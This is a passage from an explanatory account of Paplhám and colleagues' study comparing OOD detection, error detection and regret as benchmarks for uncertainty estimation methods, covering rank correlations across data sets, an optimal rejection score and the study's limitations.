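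Age estimation is the exception, with moderate agreement between the two rankings. It differs from the other data sets in its task, its loss and its use of a frozen network, and the study does not show which of these differences explains the agreement.

Predicting expected loss and detecting OOD inputs also differed as tasks in Paplhám and colleagues' small regression problem, where nothing had to be estimated. At most 1% of the inputs rejected using either task's ideal score were rejected using both.

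Detecting errors was much closer to detecting regret. Ranking the methods by how well they reduced the loss on accepted inputs gave correlations with the regret ranking of 0.96 on CIFAR-10H and 0.92 on APPA-REAL, and a median of 0.81 on the real-world collections. Paplhám and colleagues explain this with a theorem. To accept as many inputs as possible while limiting both expected loss and regret, the best score is

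$$(1-\lambda)A+\lambda E,\qquad \tfrac12\le\lambda\le1,$$

where $A$ and $E$ are the true aleatoric and epistemic parts of the loss. Only the weight $\lambda$ depends on the limits. A weight of ½ ranks inputs by total uncertainty, and a weight of 1 ranks them by regret. The density ratio is not in this family.

Error detection stops being a good substitute when most of the loss comes from ambiguity. On Treeversity#6, when the networks learned from all the annotators' labels, regret made up only 23% of the expected loss, and the correlation between the two rankings fell to 0.25.

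### Using AUROC to judge an uncertainty estimate

AUROC on OOD inputs is a sound way to choose an OOD detector if the test inputs resemble those the detector will receive, but it is poor evidence that a method estimates epistemic uncertainty well. A network could have a high AUROC because its features happen to separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs, and a method that estimates regret accurately could have a low one because the unfamiliar inputs are easy to predict. The wine test also supported this conclusion once the two colours were matched for distance.

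Conversely, accurate regret estimates are not a good reason to choose a detector, because on CIFAR-10H they gave almost no indication of detection performance.

The correlations are imprecise because they are based on only 14 methods. If we treat these methods as a random sample of possible ones, an observed correlation of 0.18 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.65. The low values on several data sets make a strong general link unlikely, but they don't show that there is no link.

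The regret ranking also depends on the loss. On CIFAR-10H, the rankings under different losses correlated with one another at only 0.25 to 0.44. Under the two alternative losses, the correlation between regret and OOD detection ranged from 0.22 to 0.53. OOD detection and regret therefore don't disagree much more than different versions of regret do. A researcher using regret as a standard has to choose a loss that matches the application.

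Paplhám and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They used one network architecture per data set and three training runs, or five for APPA-REAL. The regret they measure includes errors from a network's design and from imperfect training, which a Bayesian estimate of epistemic uncertainty isn't meant to capture. Annotators' labels also only approximate the true distribution. If people choose "cat" for an image with probability 0.9, the share of "cat" among fifty labels will typically be off by about 0.04.

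The study also measured regret on familiar images and detection on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar ones. A method could estimate regret poorly among familiar images but correctly give much higher values to unfamiliar images on which the network fails. The regret ranking would not reflect this success. Covariate-shifted images would allow a more direct test, because people could still label them with the original classes.
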